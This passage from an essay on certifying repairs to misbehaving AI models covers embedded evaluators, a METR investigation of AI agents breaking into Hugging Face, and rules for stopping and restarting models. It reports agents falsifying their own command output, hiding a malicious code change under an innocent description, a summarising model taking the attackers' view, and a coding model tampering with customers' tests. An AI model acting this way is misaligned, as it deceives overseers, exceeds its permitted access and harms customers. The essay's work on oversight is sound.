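One reply to the objection is to keep the certifier independent but give them an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how this could work. Independent evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, where they could use its internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff. Despite its name, this arrangement resembles the form of checking that IEEE calls integrated, not the one it calls embedded.

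Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to grant requests for more access or give a specific reason for refusing. The assessment would run continuously, partly so evaluators could test whether earlier corrections still worked, and a serious incident would prompt a targeted investigation. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body.

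This would give a certifier most of what is missing from a folder. The evaluators would not be certifiers, because a senior employee of the developer would review their findings and oversee the response. But a company could offer the same access terms to someone whose approval it did require.

Under the proposal, a developer might reasonably supervise evaluators, or keep them physically apart from work unrelated to the assessment, to protect trade secrets. But in OpenAI's case the missing information came from people outside the July response, and a strict boundary around the repair could have kept an evaluator from meeting them. The right to request more information would have been of limited help if the evaluator didn't know the information existed.

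Developers have tried the approach twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. It is encouraging that an outsider with access could find them, but the trial was small.

The second was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message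 board.

### How the investigators found out what was missing

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. METR began with about 80 agent records, then asked for and received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. This is a natural way to start, but it finds activity the company already knows to look for.

The investigators used the message board to check how complete their records were. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the records for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the records covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 records found with a simpler and broader search. This time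 they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to a particular agent.

From the additional records, the investigators learnt that some agents had successfully falsified the output of their own commands, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learnt that PHASEONE, a label that kept appearing in the messages, was not a stage in one of the agents' projects, as they had thought, but the name of an agent, usually one that directed much of the others' work. Even a careful, independent report written after the first visit could have been wrong about who was in charge.

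A certifier can use the same method. If the coding company hands over forty cases of tampering, the certifier can draw a random sample of customer complaints about broken tests and check how many of the sessions behind them are among the forty. If most are missing, the forty cases may not represent the tampering that the repair has to stop. This check works only if the complaints don't depend on the search that found the forty cases.

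The investigation still had substantial limits. The investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and they could request data from the company's systems but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. This material excluded the May sightings and all but one record from the weeks before the repair. The Decoder reported that METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, but the agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or how to correct it.

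The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope, so the best-informed outsiders to examine the incident never had the job of judging the July repair or the company's later ones. Their work shows that outsiders can learn a great deal in six days and that two days would not have been enough, but it can't show whether they would have made good certifiers.

### When closeness passes on the fixer's view

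A certifier who spends weeks with the repair team may pick up the team's assumptions along with its knowledge. If the engineers begin by explaining that tampering comes from training exercises with unlocked test files, the certifier will probably look hardest at test files.

A company's choice of records can pass its view of an incident on to investigators, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. At OpenAI, the first set of records reflected the company's picture of the break-in, and anyone who analysed only those records would have tended to confirm it. In this case the investigators noticed the problem and OpenAI corrected it.

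Good working relations with developers can have a subtler effect on what an evaluator writes. METR acknowledges that it depends on these relations, and that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission is unusually candid, and it doesn't show that METR softened a finding.

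AI assistants may also pick up a point of view from what they read. The records at OpenAI were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose records it was reading. One agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators had no evidence that either was lying, but they could not rule it out. If the coding company's certifier used a model to summarize the fixer's notes, they should expect similar problems and read a sample of the original sessions themselves.

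Keeping the certifier away from the team would avoid these problems, but the certifier would lose the knowledge that makes contact worthwhile. It would be better to control the order in which the certifier learns things. The certifier would first examine the original incidents, run the versions of the model from before and after the repair, and write down what they think went wrong and how they would test for it. They would read the engineers' diagnosis and interview the engineers only after that. They could then add any test the engineers' knowledge suggested, but would have to give a written reason for dropping one of their own. The teams in Anthropic's auditing game began without knowing how the model had been trained, and three of them still found its hidden objective, so a certifier with enough access may learn something useful before hearing from the engineers.

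Interviews can also reveal to the engineers what the certifier plans to test. If the certifier asks whether anyone thought about configuration files, the engineers can guess that the test probably covers them. The company can prevent the team from using this on the current attempt by freezing the model before the interviews begin. If the model fails, the certifier should write new tasks on that topic before the next attempt.

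### The handover file

Most of this depends on the fixer preparing a file for the certifier during the repair, while people still remember why they did things. The table lists what the file should contain and when the certifier should read each part.

| Part of the file | Contents | When to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Complete records of the original misbehaviour, how the company searched for them, and a second source for checking what is missing | At the start |
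| Sightings elsewhere | Related alerts and complaints from other teams, including those that somebody closed without action, with the names of the people who handled them | At the start |
| Models | Working copies from before, during and after the repair, with the instructions, filters and settings that customers use | At the start |
| Training material | Searchable data and the code for the rewards, old and new | At the start |
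| What changed | Whether the team repaired the model, its surroundings or both, and which tendencies it expects to remain | After writing a first test plan |
| Diagnosis | The suspected cause, how confident the team is, and the explanations it rejected | After writing a first test plan |
| Attempts | Every attempt, including abandoned ones, and every test or detector that the team used while making the fix | After writing a first test plan |
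| Weak points | What the team left out, where it expects the repair to fail, and any disagreement among the engineers | After writing a first test plan |
| People | Whom to interview, including at least one person who doubted the fix and one from outside the repair team | After writing a first test plan |

The fixer may not know about the sightings from other teams, so the fixer can't compile them alone. Whoever keeps the company's incident record should compile them by asking every team that runs the model whether it has seen anything similar. For OpenAI's restart on 7 July, that part of the file would have contained the May observation and the June alert.

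Engineers are most likely to leave out detail about the weak points, because an honest list makes their work look unfinished. A specific question such as "What did you exclude from the retraining, and why?" would prompt them to mention the crashing tool, while "Are there any known issues?" might not. The company should also make clear that it will not penalize engineers for weaknesses they disclose, and that it will treat weaknesses they knew about and left out more seriously.

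Along with the verdict, the certifier should list everything they asked for and did not receive, with the reason for each refusal. Whoever approves the model's return to service should read both, because the test is weaker if the certifier has not seen the model's training data.

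## Delay and divided responsibility

A thorough certifier could easily need ten days. Whether that wait is dangerous or merely expensive depends on what is running in the meantime.

The coding company has withdrawn its model from unattended use, so the model can't tamper with customers' tests unsupervised while the certifier works. The wait costs the company revenue, and customers have to get the work done some other way. If the company had instead left the model running until it had an approved fix, the delay would have been a safety problem too. At 50,000 sessions a week and a tampering rate of 2 per cent, a ten-day wait would mean about 1,400 more cases of tampering, all of which a working fix would have prevented. Engineers would then have a safety reason to complain about a slow certifier.

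The company can usually end the danger by withdrawing the model, though this may create other risks. Customers might go back to an older model that tampers more, or the withdrawn model might be one that watches for cyberattacks. But anyone who wants a fix approved quickly because the flawed version is still running should first explain why the company can't restrict that version.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

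In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune reported that the company had never paused any AI development over safety concerns before. This was the less dangerous kind of delay, because a stopped training run can't cause a break-in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total, and the published figures do not supply one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The company's expanded monitoring is a continuing expense, using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release of Astra, OpenAI's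 next model, had been delayed by some weeks, partly because of the pause and partly because the company took extra time over safety.

OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring. It has not said that it lost any time waiting for somebody's approval, so none of the delay can be attributed to a separate certifier. Still, a leading developer in a very competitive market chose to accept a delay longer than ten days, so a wait of that length for certification is not obviously impractical.

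### Outside approval of ordinary software

Software companies have long experience of outside approval, and the best-known research on it is discouraging. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), now part of Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), almost 1,000 people described how their organisations release changes. DORA sorted them into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how long restoring service took after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure.

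Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. The researchers found no evidence that this approval went with fewer failed changes. They did find that more approvals went with slower delivery and with larger batches of changes, which they expect to make each release riskier. Three of the people behind DORA had reached a similar conclusion in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they found that outside approval slowed both delivery and recovery and had no correlation with the failure rate. (The 2019 report also mentions an earlier "negative" correlation with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but this looks like a slip.)

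The figure of 2.6 is less damning than it sounds. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a step that takes time will push a team towards the lowest group even if it does no other harm. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their colleagues. They reported on their own organisations at a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether the approvals or the poor performance came first. DORA points out that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so poor performance may have led to some of the boards.

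The finding about failure rates is harder to dismiss, but the rate counts every failure equally. A change that slows a website for ten minutes before somebody reverses it adds as much to it as one that loses customers' savings. A board that prevented one disaster in ten years would be worth having, but a survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly not detect its benefit.

In British finance, technology changes caused a small share of incidents in 2019 but a larger share of the severe ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, analysed more than a million changes that firms made that year. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), changes caused 7.4 per cent of the incidents that affected customers, but 24 per cent of those that firms classed as highly severe. The firms' approval boards had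 passed more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, which led the FCA to suspect that the boards were mainly keeping changes from interfering with each other rather than checking their quality. A certifier who runs sealed tests on a model does a very different job. The FCA also found that changes succeed more often at firms with strong governance and risk management, though this is another correlation.

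DORA accepts separation of duties, the principle that no individual should control a change from beginning to end. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. This is good advice for a team that releases software every day and can undo a mistake within an hour, but it is less suited to a model that has crossed a red line, because the colleague shares the fixer's deadline and assumptions, and the damage may stay hidden for months.

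The finding about batches does apply here. If every submission to the certifier requires a ten-day wait, the training team may save up three repairs and submit them together. If the model then fails, nobody will know which repair caused the failure. DORA's more optimistic claim, that speed and stability go together, may need updating now that AI does so much of the programming. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that AI increases the amount of software that teams deliver but often reduces stability.

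### Two nurses and one dose

Adding a certifier may also make people less careful. The fixer may leave the awkward cases for the certifier to find, while the certifier may assume that a competent team has already checked them. Some evidence on this comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies of double-checking but rated only three as good. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the thirteen examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Nurses followed the policy for 52 to 97 per cent of doses, depending on the study.

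*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) provides the largest body of detailed observations. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, and a reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked looked for errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always involved a second person, but that person checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1 per cent. In 92.5 per cent of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a primed check.

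Double checks required by the policy made no significant difference to the odds of an error. The estimate was an 11 per cent reduction, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase. Where the check was optional, nurses did one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

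Only 36 of the compulsory checks were independent, so their disappointing result is weak evidence about independent checks. It isn't conclusive about primed checks either, because nurses skipped or failed to complete the check for only 231 doses, which left a small comparison group. Optional checks may have done better because the nurses who asked for them wanted a second opinion. Those nurses, or the doses they chose to check, may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

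A double check can miss an error even when it covers the right step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that reached the patient although a double check could have caught them. In 14 of these, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, responded to the review by Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. That is a reasonable reading of thin evidence. An older study, summarised in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The reduction was more than a quarter, but the researchers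 doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

These studies counted errors and didn't measure effort, so they can't show whether the first nurse took less care because a second would check. They do show how easily a compulsory second check becomes a formality. An AI company would get a primed check if the training team sent the certifier a summary of 300 clean tasks and asked for confirmation. The form would still carry two signatures, and the company could truthfully report full compliance. Having the certifier write a test plan before reading the engineers' diagnosis is meant to prevent this, and an auditor can confirm the order from the dates on the documents.

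### How an added safeguard can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce, in three ways. First, an addition can create a common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, every new guard is another person who might help thieves from the inside. Second, guards may leave the work to one another, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Third, managers may overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel better protected.

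The idea applies well beyond nuclear sites. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is a mistake to assume guards don't affect one another's performance, and thought the same problem arose in virtually any decision about how many people to assign to safety-critical work. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates in real organisations.

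For the coding company, overcompensation may be the most serious of the three, because a certifier's diligence does not prevent it. Suppose the certifier approves the model for unattended work on ordinary business software. A sales manager then tells a bank that independent experts have cleared the model, and the bank runs it unattended on its payment systems. The certificate was accurate, but the bank is relying on it for work the certifier never tested. The company can limit this by stating on the certificate what the model may be used for and requiring a new assessment for anything riskier.

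Shirking is easier to discourage. The training team should test its own repair and sign the result before submitting it, and the company should record how many of the team's submissions fail. To keep the certifier alert, the company can occasionally submit a model that it knows still tampers. If the certifier passes it, the company learns that the certifier missed a known fault, without harming a customer.

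### When separation pays

A simple model brings these costs together. Let $p$ be the probability that a fix is bad, $f_s$ the chance that the fixer would pass a bad fix, and $f_c$ the chance that a separate certifier would. Let $H$ be the harm that a wrongly approved fix does, $D$ the days of delay that separation adds, and $c$ the cost of each day. Separation pays when

$$p\,(f_s-f_c)\,H > D\,c.$$

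Suppose that 30 per cent of fixes are bad, and that a separate certifier reduces the share of bad fixes that pass from 40 to 20 per cent. Suppose also that certification adds ten days, and that each day without the model does one unit of harm. If a bad fix that passes does $H$ units of harm, the separate certifier prevents an average of $0.3 \times 0.2 \times H = 0.06H$ units per fix, while the delay causes 10. Separation is therefore worthwhile if a bad fix would do more harm than about 167 days without the model.

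That is a demanding standard for the coding model. If a day without it costs the company and its customers $100,000, the break-even damage is about $16.7 million. A bad fix that left the model tampering in 1 per cent of sessions would produce 2,000 cases in four weeks. If the company noticed the problem at that point, each case would have to do more than $8,000 of damage on average to justify the wait. Most would do far less, although one concealed fault in a bank's software might cost more than all the other cases combined. Cutting the delay to two days would lower the break-even to about $1,700 a case, so a company that wants independent certification has good reason to make it fast.

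The model's inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the false-pass rates for AI repairs, so the model is mainly useful for seeing which inputs matter.

- **Lost context.** If the certifier knows so little about the repair that they pass 45 per cent of bad fixes, against the fixer's 40 per cent, the left side becomes negative. Separation then does harm even if it causes no delay, and the harm grows with the stakes. With $H$ at 1,000 units, it would add 15 units of expected damage to the ten units of delay.
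- **Careless fixers.** If the prospect of a second check raises the share of bad fixes from 30 to 40 per cent, the break-even harm rises from 167 to 250 units. The share would have to reach 60 per cent before the certifier's benefit disappeared entirely.
- **Good fixes rejected.** If the certifier wrongly rejects one good fix in ten that the fixer would have passed, and each rejection costs another month, the average delay grows by about two days and the break-even rises to about 200 units.

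When the possible harm is very large, the delay hardly matters. If that harm is 10,000 units, a certifier who reduced false passes by one percentage point would prevent 30 units of expected damage and add ten units of delay. The certifier's competence matters much more, because one who increased false passes by a percentage point would add 30 units of expected damage.

The calculation changes if the flawed model stays in use while the fix awaits certification. Suppose a bad fix leaves the model exactly as harmful as before. A ten-day wait adds ten days of harm when the fix is good, which is 70 per cent of the time, so it adds seven days on average. In 6 per cent of cases, the certifier catches a bad fix that the fixer would have passed. The wait prevents more harm than it adds only if each of those bad fixes would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than about 117 days. A company that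 refuses to withdraw a dangerous model therefore has a poor case for holding back a promising fix, provided the fix is unlikely to make things worse.

### Anyone may stop it, but not everyone may restart it

Stopping a model by mistake usually does much less harm than restarting one by mistake. One response is to let anyone stop a model or return to an earlier version, but let only a separate certifier put the repaired model back into use. If failing to stop a misbehaving model would do 167 times as much harm as a day's pause, pausing for a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of misbehaviour is above about 0.6 per cent, so an engineer with a vague suspicion shouldn't need several approvals to act on it.

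OpenAI has adopted something like the stopping half of this rule for its internal training and tests. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff advised letting the agents' run continue. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

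The rule leaves some room for bias, because the research team whose run is at stake helps decide whether the alarm is false. Requiring agreement from someone outside that team would be safer, and that person could be on call, as the security staff are.

OpenAI has said less about restarting. After the break-in it first restored limited code execution, then reviewed its research projects one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others had to wait for further changes. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company resumed its large training run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but doesn't name anyone who judged that they were. The gradual approach is still sensible, because it makes waiting less disruptive and each small restart provides evidence about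 the next one.

A strict version of the asymmetric rule could defeat its own purpose. If the coding company has one false alarm a week and every restart takes ten days, the model will hardly ever run, and staff will learn not to raise alarms. The company therefore needs a quick way to resume after a false alarm. An independent person on call could confirm within hours that nothing had gone wrong and that nobody had changed the model. Full certification would be needed only if the model had misbehaved or engineers had changed it.

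Rolling back also needs a limit, because the earlier version may have the same fault or an older one that people have forgotten. Staff should be free to return only to a version that the company has cleared for the same use and has no new reason to distrust. Within that limit, nobody has to wait for outside approval to restore a working service, so the rule avoids one of the problems reported in *Accelerate*.

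### Emergency fixes

Sometimes a company can't safely withdraw a model or leave it as it is. If a hospital relies on a model to check for dangerous drug interactions, and the model has started hiding its mistakes, switching it off might immediately harm patients. In such cases, the fixer should be able to install an emergency repair at once, with a colleague's review, and the certifier should assess it afterwards.

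Some evidence about urgent changes is reassuring. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that, in the FCA's data, 1.5 per cent of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes and 3.8 per cent of major ones. The FCA suggested that firms may be more alert to risk in an emergency. It also suggested that an incident may already have been open when the firm made the change, so staff might not have recorded a further failure separately. Emergency changes may also have been smaller than major ones. The figures don't show that a hurried retraining of an AI model would be equally safe.

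Later review works only if the emergency approval expires. Otherwise, once the model is running and customers are content, the certifier's work will always seem less urgent than something else. The company could set a limit, such as seven days, after which the model goes back to restricted use unless the certifier has approved the repair or someone senior has explained in writing why the review needs more time. The certifier should also be free to reject a repair that has caused no visible trouble, since a few days without problems are weak evidence that a rare behaviour has been fixed.

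Engineers may be tempted to call an ordinary repair an emergency, just as loan officers altered applications to avoid a second review. Someone outside the training team should therefore decide whether the emergency is real. DORA advises organisations to make their normal process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too, which would remove much of the temptation. A certifier can't write and run thorough tests in an hour, but can prepare much in advance, including a reserve of sealed tasks and a working copy of the customers' set-up.

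### Matching the check to the harm

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in software approval. Doing so wastes reviewers' attention and creates a queue. A certifier who needs ten days for each repair can handle about 36 a year, working every day. Six serious repairs would leave plenty of spare time, but if the company also sent the certifier every adjustment to the model's tone, the repair of a dangerous fault might have to wait behind a minor change. Airlines avoid this by requiring separate inspection only for work that could endanger the aircraft.

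With the invented figures above, the longest wait worth accepting is 0.06 days per unit of harm. A fault that could do 50 units of harm would justify waiting up to three days, and one that could do 1,000 would justify up to two months. The coding company could turn this into a rule like the one below.

| What someone wants to do | Approval needed beforehand | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
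| Stop the model, restrict it or return to a cleared version | None | The certifying team reads the log the next working day |
| Restart an unchanged model after a false alarm | An independent person on call | An auditor reviews a sample of such decisions |
| Make a minor change, such as adjusting the tone of replies | A colleague | The certifying team tests a random sample |
| Install an emergency repair in a model that the company can't safely withdraw | A colleague, after someone outside the team confirms the emergency | Approval expires in seven days unless the certifier approves the repair |
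| Return a model to service after it crossed a red line | A separate certifier, using sealed tests | Another team rechecks a sample of repairs after three months |

A change's severity should depend on what the model could do when customers use it, not on the size of the change. A one-line edit to the system prompt might remove the only instruction that keeps the coding model away from test files, while weeks of retraining might affect only its spelling. Engineers will sometimes misclassify a change, so the random tests of minor changes also help the company measure how often they do.
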